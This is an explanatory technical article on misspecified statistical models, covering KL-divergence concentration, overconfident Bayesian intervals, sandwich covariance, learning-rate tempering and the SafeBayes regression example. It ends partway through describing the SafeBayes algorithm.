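# Statistical model misspecification and robust inference

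## What a learner finds when no candidate model is true

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, each a candidate description of how some data came about. The model is misspecified when the set does not contain the distribution that produced the data. Most models in practical use are misspecified to some degree, because relationships are not quite straight lines, errors are not quite bell-shaped, and people differ in ways that nobody measured. Since the 1960s statisticians have worked out how misspecification affects estimates, error bars and forecasts. Robust inference is the common name for methods that keep some guarantee when the model is wrong.

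The direction of the error matters as well as its size, particularly when safety depends on the model. Engineers may want to use a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, to block any proposed action whose predicted chance of harm is too high. This check still protects against harm if the model overestimates danger, but it can let harmful actions through if the model underestimates it.

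### The vocabulary, with a coin

Suppose a model of a coin has two candidates, one with a heads probability of 0.3 and one with 0.6. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. For the tosses heads, heads, tails, the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for the first candidate and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 for the second. Maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method, picks the candidate with the highest likelihood, which here is the second.

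A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the candidates before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the candidate's likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. With equal priors, the three tosses above give the 0.6 candidate a posterior probability of about 0.70. The learner forecasts the next toss using the predictive distribution, which is the average of the candidates' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities. Here it gives heads a probability of 0.51 (own calculation).

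Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise. He leaves open whether the data or the model is at fault, since an outlier may be a recording error or a real feature that the model lacks. Misspecification can also be partial. Shalizi points out in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards* that a family of models can match the conditional averages in the data but get the rest of the distribution wrong, which is harmless if only the averages are needed.

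### Why learning heads for the closest candidate

To say where a learner with a misspecified model ends up, one needs a measure of how wrong each candidate is. The relevant one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write g for the true distribution and p for a candidate. Then

KL(g ‖ p) = the average, over data drawn from g, of log g(x) − log p(x).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by forecasting with p when g is true. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p equals g and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is always taken over the true distribution.

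The link to learning takes two steps. By the law of large numbers, a candidate's average log-likelihood per observation settles down to its expected value under g. And since log g(x) is the same whichever candidate one looks at, the candidate with the highest expected log-likelihood is also the one with the smallest KL divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore ends on that closest candidate, which the literature also calls the pseudo-true parameter. For Bayes the same quantity sits in an exponent. After n observations the posterior odds between candidates a and b are roughly

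prior odds × exp( n × [KL(g ‖ b) − KL(g ‖ a)] ).

The prior odds are fixed, while the likelihood ratio favoring the closest candidate grows exponentially with the amount of data, so posterior mass gathers around that candidate. Statisticians call this concentration.

These results are due to Huber, Berk and White. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, names Berk and Huber as the first to study the problem, independently of each other. Huber (1967), working in the classical tradition, gave very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimate has a definite limit even though the model is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, treated the Bayesian case. Berk mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation only in passing, but White made it central and added tests for misspecification.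 Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters.

The posterior concentrates only under certain conditions. Berk proved that it ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier, but this set may have several members, and then the posterior need not settle at all. Suppose a coin is fair and the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and each toss moves the log-odds between them by 0.405 up or down with equal chance. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, with typical swings of about 4 nats after 100 tosses and 40 after 10,000 (own calculation). At most moments the learner is nearly certain of one candidate, but it keeps switching between them indefinitely. In richer models, concentration can also fail for reasons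 unrelated to ties. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, traces one such failure to the shape of the candidate set, and the SafeBayes repair addresses it.

### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

If the coin in the earlier example is fair, the KL divergence is 0.087 nats for the candidate 0.3 and 0.020 nats for 0.6. Each head adds 0.693 to the log-odds in favour of 0.6 and each tail subtracts 0.560, so the log-odds grow by 0.067 a toss on average. The table shows how a learner with equal priors updates when exactly half the tosses are heads (own calculation).

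| Tosses | Posterior odds, 0.6 against 0.3 | Forecast probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.498 |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 0.590 |
| 100 | about 800 to 1 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁹ to 1 | 0.600 |

The odds column shows that the learner becomes nearly certain of a false candidate. Perhaps more surprisingly, its forecast is worse after 100 tosses than before the first one. At ten tosses the forecast is almost exactly right, because weights of two thirds on 0.6 and one third on 0.3 happen to give an average of one half. Further tosses then move the forecast away from that value.

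Real sequences do not always split evenly, which matters in short runs. A fair coin gives 44 heads or fewer in about 14% of 100-toss sequences, and in those the posterior favours 0.3 over the candidate closer to the truth. By 1,000 tosses, it still favours 0.3 in fewer than one sequence in 2,000 (own calculation). With little data, a misspecified learner may therefore be confident in the worse of its false candidates, though more data fixes this particular problem.

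More tosses shrink the error that comes from luck in sampling, but they do not reduce the 0.020 nats between the closest candidate and the truth. Jewson contrasts this with a bad prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows. In the coin example, a prior of 1,000 to 1 against the 0.6 candidate takes about 100 tosses to overcome. The true value of 0.5 is not on the list of candidates, which amounts to a prior probability of zero, so no number of tosses can make it more probable. If it were on the list, even at a million to one against, it would become as probable as 0.6 after about 680 tosses (own calculation). Outside of toy examples, though, nobody knows which candidate to add.

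The posterior also doesn't show that every candidate is false. It compares the candidates only with one another, so a probability near one means only that the others did worse. Checking the winning candidate's predictions against the data can reveal the problem. It predicts 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the observed 500 is more than six standard deviations lower. White's tests check for this kind of mismatch more generally. They can show that a model is wrong, but they can't by themselves identify what should replace it.

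### Closest on average, and the question one cares about

The closest candidate forecasts typical data better than the other candidates do, as scored by log-likelihood, but it may not be good for other purposes. White noted that the limit of the estimate may or may not be right for the parameters of interest.

The KL divergence does not take into account which outcomes are harmful. Suppose the harm to be avoided is a run of ten tails, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 with a fair coin. The 0.6 candidate, which the data favor, puts it at about 1 in 9,500, too low by a factor of nine. The 0.3 candidate, which the data eliminated, puts it at about 1 in 35, far too high (own calculation). A learner worried about ten tails would have been safer with the 0.3 candidate. If the harm is ten heads, the 0.6 candidate errs on the cautious side, overestimating the chance by a factor of six.

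When harms are rare, a learner can favour the candidate that understates the danger. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 trials, and the model contains two candidates, one with a rate ten times too low and one with a rate ten times too high. Their KL divergences are 0.00014 and 0.00067 nats, so the learner ends up with the low-rate candidate (own calculation). The high-rate candidate loses a little likelihood on each of the many trials without an accident, and these losses add up to more than the low-rate candidate's large losses on the few accidents. This holds when both rates are wrong by the same factor, and other pairs of candidates can give the opposite result, but it shows that ordinary learning does not always lean towards caution.

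The same gap arises in more realistic economic problems. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) considers officials who want to set a subsidy for some treatment, where the ideal subsidy equals the treatment's average effect on everybody. Researchers often estimate such effects with an instrument, something that nudges people into treatment more or less at random. The standard model assumes that the effect is the same for everybody. If it is not, then under the usual conditions a single instrument recovers the average effect among the people whom the nudge moves into treatment. Even with an unlimited sample, the subsidy would be off by the difference between that average and the average for everybody.

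Andrews and colleagues then ask when a Bayesian decision-maker should act on the pseudo-true value anyway. (Their pseudo-true value minimizes a weighted distance rather than the KL divergence, but the difficulty is the same.) To isolate the problem, they assume that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. They find prior beliefs that justify relying on the pseudo-true value, but under these beliefs, misspecification is negligible, and is still assumed to be as small as possible even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. The result no longer holds if the prior changes slightly. This seems fairly damaging to the practice of reporting only the closest candidate. They also propose an interval around the pseudo-true value that widens as the model's conflict with the data gets worse. It has the right average coverage for the true quantity under a class of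 priors, though that class is itself an assumption.

### Knowing that the truth is not on the list

Bernardo and Smith named these situations in 1994, and their terms are still used. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) define them in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. A problem is M-closed when one of the candidate models is true, although nobody knows which. It is M-open when the analyst knows that the true model is not among the candidates and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power. In the intermediate M-complete case, the analyst has a fuller model in mind but works with the simpler candidates for convenience. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the literature does not entirely agree on the border between M-complete and M-open, but the distinction that matters here is between M-closed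 and the other two. Yao and colleagues argue that averaging models by their posterior probabilities suits the M-closed case, but that in the other cases the average collapses onto the single closest model as data accumulate.

A prior probability of 0.5 for a candidate model normally means an even chance that the model is true. If the analyst knows that every candidate is false, it is hard to say what the probability means. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes this as the main objection to Bayesian model averaging in M-open problems but, like most of the literature, assumes that users can tolerate this ambiguity.

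A different reading of Bayes' rule takes away some of the discomfort. The posterior is the solution of an optimization problem. Among all ways q of spreading weight over the candidates, it is the one that minimizes

(average over q of the candidates' log-loss on the data) + KL(q ‖ prior),

where a candidate's log-loss is its negative log-likelihood. The KL divergence here compares two sets of weights and has nothing to do with the true distribution. The formula trades fit to the data against distance from the starting point, and nowhere does it require a true candidate. Jewson credits the clearest account to Bissiri and colleagues, whose *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) also explains why the penalty takes this form. If updating on the data in two batches is to give the same answer as updating on everything at once, the penalty has to be the KL divergence. The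 log-loss is more open to choice, and replacing it with another loss is one of the main repairs for data with outliers.

The formula makes sense of Bayes' rule in an M-open problem, but it doesn't make the rule's answer a good one. Jewson's condition is that the user must agree that the formula measures the right thing, and the coin example shows why a user might not. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior scores 72.05. Weights of two thirds and one third forecast the fair coin perfectly but score worse, at 73.64 (own calculation). The formula averages the candidates' separate losses, so a mixture's score doesn't improve when one candidate's error cancels another's.

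One can change any part of the formula: the loss, the weight of the data relative to the prior, or the way candidate models combine into a forecast. One can also leave the learning unchanged and make the decision more cautious. All of these repairs have worked examples, from blood samples to photographs of birds. For each repair, one can ask which errors it removes and whether it makes the learner err on the safe side.

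## A Gaussian model with the wrong spread: overconfident intervals and how to widen them

Suppose a laboratory measures some quantity 100 times to estimate its average. It models the measurements as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The measurements are normal, but their variance is 4. The closest distribution in the model has the right mean, so the estimate still approaches the true average as measurements accumulate, but the intervals around it are too narrow for the amount of data.

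With a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean over any other, the posterior after n measurements is a normal distribution centred on the sample average, with variance 1/n. The 95% credible interval, which spans the central 95% of the posterior, extends 1.96/√n to either side, or 0.196 for 100 measurements. But the sample average varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2/√n, or 0.2. The interval's coverage, the share of samples in which it contains the true mean, is therefore only 67%. At higher confidence levels, the miss rate is wrong by a larger factor. A 99.9% interval covers the mean 90% of the time, so it misses in one sample in ten instead of one in a thousand (own calculation). More data don't improve the coverage, because the interval's width and the sample average's typical error shrink at the same rate.

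Anyone who noticed the problem could fix it by treating the variance as a second unknown, since the model would then include the true distribution. The example represents defects that nobody has noticed or that nobody knows how to model. Even estimating the variance is sometimes not enough. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, simulated a regression in which the noise was larger at high values of one input, and fitted a normal model with a single noise variance estimated from the data. The model's 95% regions covered the true coefficients 81% of the time with 100 observations and 77% with 1,000.

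### The posterior's spread and the estimate's spread

Two numbers explain the 67%. Both describe how the log-likelihood of a single observation changes with the parameter θ at the closest candidate, on average over the true distribution:

H = − average of ∂² log p(x; θ)/∂θ², the curvature

J = average of (∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ)², the variance of the slope

In the example, log p is a constant minus (x − θ)²/2. Its slope in θ is x − θ, which has variance 4, and its second derivative is −1. So H = 1 and J = 4 (own calculation).

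The width of the posterior depends on H alone. Near the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the log-likelihood of n observations falls by about nH(θ − θ̂)²/2, and exponentiating this gives a normal curve with variance 1/(nH). The variability of the estimate also depends on J. The estimate is the point where the n slopes sum to zero. At the closest candidate, they sum to a random amount with variance nJ. Since the total slope changes by nH for each unit of θ, the distance between the estimate and the closest candidate is that sum divided by nH. The variance of the estimate is therefore nJ/(nH)², or J/(nH²).

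With several parameters, H and J are matrices, and the covariance of the estimate is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, H equals J and the sandwich covariance reduces to H⁻¹/n, which matches the posterior covariance. In the laboratory's case, the posterior variance is 1/n and the sandwich variance is 4/n.

The classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this agreement for correct models. With enough data, the posterior becomes a normal distribution with the same spread as the maximum likelihood estimate, which is why Bayesian credible intervals usually also work as confidence intervals. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to wrong models. The posterior still becomes normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, and so concentrates on the closest candidate, but its covariance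 is H⁻¹/n instead of the sandwich. Their example of a normal model with the wrong variance shows that the posterior can be too narrow or too wide. If the true variance were 1/4, the laboratory's 95% interval would cover the mean more than 99.9% of the time (own calculation).

Their proof requires a unique closest candidate, a prior density that is continuous and positive around it, a fairly smooth log-likelihood, and a posterior that concentrates at the usual 1/√n rate. Other versions of the theorem have weaker conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) requires the posterior to concentrate but not at any particular rate. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the technical smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave. The wrong width therefore arises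 in more than a few unusual models.

Bochkina points out that when the true distribution is unknown, no unbiased estimator of the closest candidate can have a smaller variance than the sandwich, so the sandwich is not an especially cautious choice. Non-Bayesian researchers have long used it for error bars, and Andrews and colleagues describe White's version as widely adopted. It corrects only the interval for the closest candidate, which is the true mean here but may not be the quantity of interest in other cases, as with the subsidy.

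### What the narrow interval costs

The narrow posterior does no harm if the laboratory reports only its best guess of the mean, because the posterior's centre is right. It can do harm when a decision depends on the spread. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, compared the ordinary posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. In large samples, inference from the artificial posterior generally has a lower average loss over repeated samples than inference from the ordinary one.

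Suppose the laboratory has to set a limit that should lie above the true mean, and each unit of shortfall is penalized 19 times as heavily as each unit of excess. The best limit is then the 95th percentile of the posterior, if the posterior has the right width. With 100 measurements, the ordinary posterior, which is too narrow, puts the limit 0.16 above the sample average, and the sandwich posterior puts it 0.33 above. The ordinary posterior's limit falls below the true mean in 21% of samples instead of 5%, and its average loss is 52% higher (own calculation).

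### Slowing the learner down

The simplest repair is to keep the model but give the data less weight. Raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, multiplies the curvature by η, so the posterior variance becomes 1/(ηnH). Setting this equal to J/(nH²) gives η = H/J, which is 1/4 in the example. The laboratory's 100 measurements then count as 25, and the interval doubles in width and has 95% coverage. If the true variance were 1/4, the original interval would be too wide, and the same formula would give η = 4. A correct model needs η = 1 (own calculation).

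The formula uses the true distribution, which the laboratory doesn't know, so the laboratory has to estimate η from the data. One way is trial and error with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed data with replacement and treats the original estimate as the true value. In an algorithm that Syring and Martin published in 2019, the user computes a credible region for each resampled data set, finds the share of regions that contain the original estimate, and adjusts η until that share reaches the desired level. In the example, about 67% of the intervals would contain the original estimate at η = 1, and about 95% at η = 1/4.

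This takes a lot of computation, because every trial value of η needs a new posterior for every resampled data set. Onizuka timed it on the publication counts of 915 biochemists, where it took about 26 minutes, compared with two seconds for methods that use a formula. The chosen η also depends on the desired coverage level, so a 90% interval and a 99% interval may come from different posteriors. Overconfident intervals also occur with real data, such as these counts. The Poisson model predicted too few biochemists with no publications, and four methods gave values of η between 0.32 and 0.46. Ordinary Bayesian intervals would need to be 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide (own calculation).

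Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, also in 2019, started from another kind of resampling, the loss-likelihood bootstrap. In each round, as Bochkina describes it, the analyst gives the observations random weights that sum to one and finds the parameter value with the smallest weighted loss. For the laboratory this is simply a weighted average of the measurements. Over many rounds the values spread out with a covariance that approaches the sandwich. The procedure has no obvious place for a chosen prior, but a power posterior does, and Lyddon and colleagues pick η so that the power posterior has the same Fisher information (roughly, the same precision summed over the parameters) as the bootstrap:

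η = trace(HJ⁻¹H) / trace(H),

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. With a single parameter this is H/J again, so it gives the laboratory 1/4.

Holmes and Walker (2017) set η so that the expected information gain from the tempered update matches that from an ordinary Bayesian update. Their rule doesn't take coverage into account, so there is no particular reason to expect it to give 1/4. SafeBayes, which chooses η by how well the learner predicts each observation from the earlier ones, isn't designed to achieve coverage either.

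Wu and Martin compared several of these methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2023). In a problem with one parameter, matching Fisher information gave roughly the nominal coverage. They also tried severely misspecified regressions, some with noise whose size depended on an input and some with heavy-tailed noise. According to Onizuka, no method handled severe misspecification in every case, but Syring and Martin's tended to do well on coverage. This may be because it tunes coverage directly.

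### One learning rate for several parameters

Regressions are harder partly because they have several parameters, and η slows the learning of all of them equally. Suppose the laboratory measures two unrelated quantities, A and B. The model assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 1 for A and 5 for B, so the interval for A needs η = 1 and the interval for B needs η = 1/5. The table shows the coverage of both 95% intervals at various learning rates (own calculation). Onizuka's rule, in the third row, sets η to trace(H)/trace(J), which minimizes a measure of the distance between the tempered posterior and a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance.

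| Learning rate | Coverage for A | Coverage for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 95% | 62% |
| 0.60 (Lyddon and colleagues) | 98.9% | 74% |
| 0.33 (Onizuka) | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.20 | over 99.99% | 95% |

Onizuka proves that his rule never gives a larger η than the one from Lyddon and colleagues, so it tends to give wider intervals. He compared the rules in 1,000 repetitions of a simulated regression with four coefficients and uneven noise. Regions from Lyddon and colleagues' rule had 45% coverage with 100 observations and 79% with 1,000, while Onizuka's had 92% at both sample sizes. With 100 observations, even the uncorrected normal model did much better than the older rule, with 81% coverage. The older rule probably does badly in small samples because it divides by an estimate of J, which is usually harder to estimate than H.

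A user who wants at least 95% coverage for both quantities can use the smallest of the required rates, 1/5, and accept an interval for A that is 2.2 times as wide as it needs to be. Bochkina thinks such conservative inference can be sufficient for some problems but is unlikely to be efficient. It is the safer choice when the danger is an interval that is too narrow.

Frazier and co-authors (2023) avoid the compromise by dropping the learning rate and changing the likelihood term itself. They replace the log-likelihood, as Jewson explains, with a quadratic form that combines its gradient with an estimate of the gradient's variance. In outline, if ḡ(θ) is the average slope over the data, the new term is

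−n ḡ(θ)ᵀ J⁻¹ ḡ(θ) / 2.

Near the estimate, ḡ(θ) is roughly −H(θ − θ̂). Substituting this gives a curvature of HJ⁻¹H, whose inverse is the sandwich matrix H⁻¹JH⁻¹. This leaves A's squared error unchanged and divides B's by 5, which brings both intervals to 95% coverage (own calculation). However, the user has to estimate the whole matrix J, which is difficult when there are many parameters.

An older approach, by Ribatet, Cooley and Davison, keeps the likelihood but uses a matrix to stretch and rotate the parameters so that the posterior has the right covariance. Bochkina reports that this seems to work in practice but has no decision-theoretic justification yet.

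### Learning the learning rate

If η were given a prior and learned along with the mean, its estimate would drift towards 0 whatever the true variance was (own calculation). This is because the probability density of a measurement in the laboratory's model is never above 0.4, so the likelihood of a long data set is tiny, and lowering η always brings it closer to one.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, therefore learn η from held-out data, using two scores. The score for estimation is the joint probability of the whole held-out batch under the posterior. When the batch is large, this score favours the η that gives the closest candidate the highest posterior density. For the laboratory, that η is 1/(n × the squared error of the sample average). With 100 measurements, it is 1 if the average is off by 0.1 and 1/16 if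 the average is off by 0.4 (own calculation). This η is therefore suited to the particular sample, while the sandwich-based rules are designed to give the right coverage over many samples.

A held-out batch large enough to determine η would also determine the mean, so the method seems less useful for a problem this simple. Most of Lee and colleagues' examples combine several data sets, where the user can give less weight to one whose model looks doubtful. They score predictions by the probability of each held-out observation separately. With plenty of training data, this score carries little information about η, because the forecasts hardly depend on η.

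Zafar and Nicholls proposed in 2024 to use a posterior predictive check instead. The user simulates new data from the fitted model, compares their log-likelihood with that of the real data, and takes the smallest η at which the check doesn't reject the model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) shows that this cannot work for normal linear models with a fixed variance and a flat prior, because the p-value of the check is exactly the same at every η. Tempering moves the simulated means, but the simulated measurements still scatter around them with a variance of 1. The laboratory's real measurements scatter far more, so the check rejects every learning rate, including the one that repairs the interval. If the true variance were 1/4, the check would accept every rate, and the user would take the smallest on the list even though the interval needs η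 = 4.

With an unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends on the sample size, the number of coefficients and η, but not on the data. The choice of η is therefore fixed before any data are collected, usually at the smallest rate on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the resulting 90% forecast intervals covered 97% to 99% of new values and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out data. These exact results hold for normal models with such priors, and Le does not dispute Zafar and Nicholls's findings on a more complex model of how word meanings change. The laboratory can still use the check to detect that its variance is wrong, but not to choose η.

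### The chance of a value above 4

So far the laboratory has cared only about the mean. Suppose now that the true mean is 0 and that a single measurement above 4 would be dangerous. The true probability of such a measurement is 2.3%, but a normal distribution with the right mean and a variance of 1 gives 0.003%, about 700 times too low (own calculation).

Widening the interval for the mean barely changes the forecast for a new measurement. The forecast variance is the sum of the variance of 1 that the model assigns to every measurement and the posterior variance of the mean, 1/(ηn). With 100 measurements that average zero, lowering η from 1 to 1/4 raises this sum from 1.01 to 1.04. The forecast chance of a value above 4 rises from 0.0034% to 0.0044%, which is still about 500 times too low. To raise the forecast variance to 4 by tempering alone, the laboratory would need η = 1/300, and its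 100 measurements would then carry only as much weight as a third of one measurement (own calculation). Frazier and co-authors' method doesn't help, because it also corrects only the uncertainty about the mean.

The laboratory could find this particular error by counting the measurements above 4. A set of 100 measurements has a 90% chance of containing at least one, but under the model that chance is 0.3%. Counting is less useful for rarer dangers, where the model's error is larger. The true chance of a value above 8 is about 1 in 32,000, so 100 measurements will almost never include one, and the model's probability for such a value is too low by a factor of about 50 billion (own calculation).

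## A regression that picks ever more complex models, and the SafeBayes repair

In the laboratory example only the error bar was wrong, but in a regression, where the learner also has to work out which inputs matter, a false assumption about noise can make the estimate itself wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a case in which the posterior moves away from the closest candidate as data arrive and forecasts badly for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) published a shorter version with a clearer explanation under the same title. Their repair, SafeBayes, picks a learning rate from the data.

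### Half the points lie exactly on the line

The simplest version of the experiment fits polynomials. The simulation tosses a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, the input X is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the output Y is normal noise with mean zero. If it lands tails, X and Y are both 0. The mean of Y is therefore zero at every X. The analyst considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same unknown variance everywhere, which is false because the points at (0, 0) have no noise.

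The closest candidate is a flat line at zero, with half the noise variance of the noisy points. It belongs to the simplest of the 51 models, which has about 56% of the prior probability (own calculation). It also has the smallest average squared error of any candidate, and its variance equals that error, so a learner that concentrated on it would give users of linear regression what they normally want. Instead, the posterior puts most of its mass on polynomials of increasingly high degree. With 100 points, the average fitted curve is right at X = 0 and far from zero at most other inputs. If the analyst deletes the points at (0, 0), ordinary Bayes fits well, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

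The main experiments replace the polynomial terms with up to 50 or up to 100 independent normal inputs, of which only the first four affect Y. As before, half the points have every input and the output at zero. With up to 50 inputs, the squared error of ordinary Bayes, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the closest candidate until about 100 observations. Always predicting zero would have given only 1.8 times the closest candidate's error (own calculation). Ordinary Bayes was also overconfident, as its actual squared error was larger than the error it predicted.

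Ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. In control runs without the zero points, where the noise was constant as the model assumes, it found the right four inputs and forecast well, and the additional 50 inputs made almost no difference.

The same thing happened in a ridge regression, which uses all 50 inputs in a single model and has a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The trouble therefore doesn't depend on averaging over models of different sizes. Bayes recovered in the ridge regression too, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Putting equal prior probability on every model size didn't help. A prior recommended by Raftery and colleagues protected ordinary Bayes at first, but it stopped working when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of zero points.

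### A good forecast made of bad candidates

In the coin example, a mixture of the wrong candidates 0.3 and 0.6 forecast almost perfectly until further tosses concentrated the posterior on one of them. The regression has so many candidates that the posterior can keep forming useful mixtures for much longer.

An ideal forecast for the regression data would be very narrow at X = 0 and wide elsewhere. No single candidate can provide this, since each has the same noise variance at every input. A mixture of high-degree polynomials can, if they all pass close to (0, 0) and have a small noise variance. The curves nearly coincide at X = 0, so their averaged forecast is narrow there, and they differ at other inputs, which widens it. A mixture of flat lines can't do this, because flat lines that differ at one input differ by the same amount at all of them. Complex models therefore get a higher likelihood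 because their coefficients are uncertain, even though the extra terms have nothing to do with Y.

The table gives an invented example, scaled so that the closest candidate has variance 1 and the noisy points have variance 2. Each curve in the mixture has noise variance 0.1. At the noisy points, the curves scatter with variance 0.9 around a value that is off by 1 (own calculation).

| Forecast | Log-loss at zero points | Log-loss at noisy points | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
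|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest candidate | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of curves | −0.23 | 2.42 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| A single curve from the mixture | −0.23 | 19.27 | 9.52 | 1.95 |

The mixture gains more at the zero points than it loses at the noisy ones, so its average log-loss is 0.33 nats per observation lower than the closest candidate's, but its squared error is 50% higher. The single curves do badly on both measures, mainly because a curve with such a small noise variance puts nearly all its probability near a wrong value at the noisy points.

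Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a Bayesian forecast beats the closest candidate in total log-loss on the observed data. The name comes from information theory, where log-loss is the length of a compressed message. They report that in one run of the main experiment, hypercompression lasted until about the 100th observation, with a lead of more than 30 nats at about the 90th. If the model and the prior were right, the probability of the Bayesian forecast leading a candidate drawn from the prior by at least K nats would be at most e^(−K). For a 30-nat lead, this bound is less than one in ten trillion.

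This behavior is consistent with a result that goes back to Barron (1998). Whether or not the model is correct, the expected total log-loss of the Bayesian forecasts exceeds that of the closest candidate by at most a small amount, which here grows like log n. The bound limits only how much worse the forecasts can be, so ordinary Bayes can satisfy it by concentrating on the closest candidate or by mixing bad candidates into a forecast that does better than the closest one.

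The good log-loss doesn't carry over to squared error, because the two measures are tied together only within the model. For a single candidate with variance σ²,

expected log-loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

Of two candidates with the same variance, the one with the smaller log-loss therefore has the smaller squared error. The formula doesn't apply to a mixture whose variance changes with X.

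Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that ordinary Bayes is adequate for someone who wants only a low log-loss, for instance to compress data. The failure matters to someone who wants the regression line or an accurate estimate of its average error.

None of this can happen if the model is convex, meaning that every mixture of its candidates is itself a candidate. No mixture can then be closer to the truth than the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign when mixing doesn't help and bad when it does. Bochkina traces the failure of concentration to this problem with the model's shape. A linear regression model with normal errors isn't convex. Although an average of two lines is a line, a mixture of two normal distributions with different means isn't normal. To make the model convex, the analyst would have to allow mixtures of any number of normal distributions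 at every input, which is impractical.

### Which theorems fail, and what is proved

The results of Berk and of Kleijn and van der Vaart do not rule out such behaviour, because their conditions are stricter than those that suffice for a correct model. One of the weakest known conditions for a misspecified model, due to De Blasi and Walker (2013), requires that, for any chosen radius, a finite number of balls of that radius cover the whole model. The radius is measured in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the condition holds with 50 or 100 inputs, which is consistent with the eventual recovery. It fails with no limit on the number of inputs, because no finite number of small balls covers all the candidates. An unlimited list would cause no such difficulty if one of the finite models were correct.

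The claim that Bayes would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs is an extrapolation from its slower recovery with 100, since unlimited inputs can't be simulated. Grünwald and van Ommen say they haven't proved inconsistency in the regression. Even if Bayes does eventually recover, an analyst with 100 observations still has a problem.

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, studied a related problem in which a learner sorts cases into classes and has infinitely many candidates. Their data also include points that are too easy. They proved that, when the model is misspecified, the posterior can keep most of its mass on bad candidates forever, although the bad candidates it favors keep changing. Grünwald and van Ommen, however, call this classification model much more artificial than their regression.

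Part of the reason is that misspecification makes a bad candidate more likely to fit the data best by chance. Suppose a model allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as a coin's probability of heads. If the true probability is 0.8, the candidate 0.2 fits better after 50 tosses in about one in two million sequences. If the true probability is 0.6, then 0.8 is still the closest candidate, but 0.2 fits better in about 6% of sequences (own calculation). With two candidates, this problem disappears as data accumulate, but with infinitely many bad candidates, there may always be some that fit better than the best one.

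### The SafeBayes algorithm

SafeBayes keeps the model and the prior, and chooses how fast to learn by scoring the power posterior on each new observation:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment uses 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the power posterior from the earlier ones.
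3. Compute every candidate's log-loss on the new observation, and average these losses with the posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages over all observations, and choose the η with the smallest total. If several tie, take the largest.

The quantity to minimize is

S(η) = Σᵢ averageθ [ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ],

where the average is over the power posterior with rate η, given the first i − 1 observations.

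The obvious Bayesian alternative is to choose η by marginal likelihood, the probability that the learner's successive forecasts give to the data. This differs only in the order of two operations, because it averages the candidates' probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

Σᵢ −log averageθ [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ].

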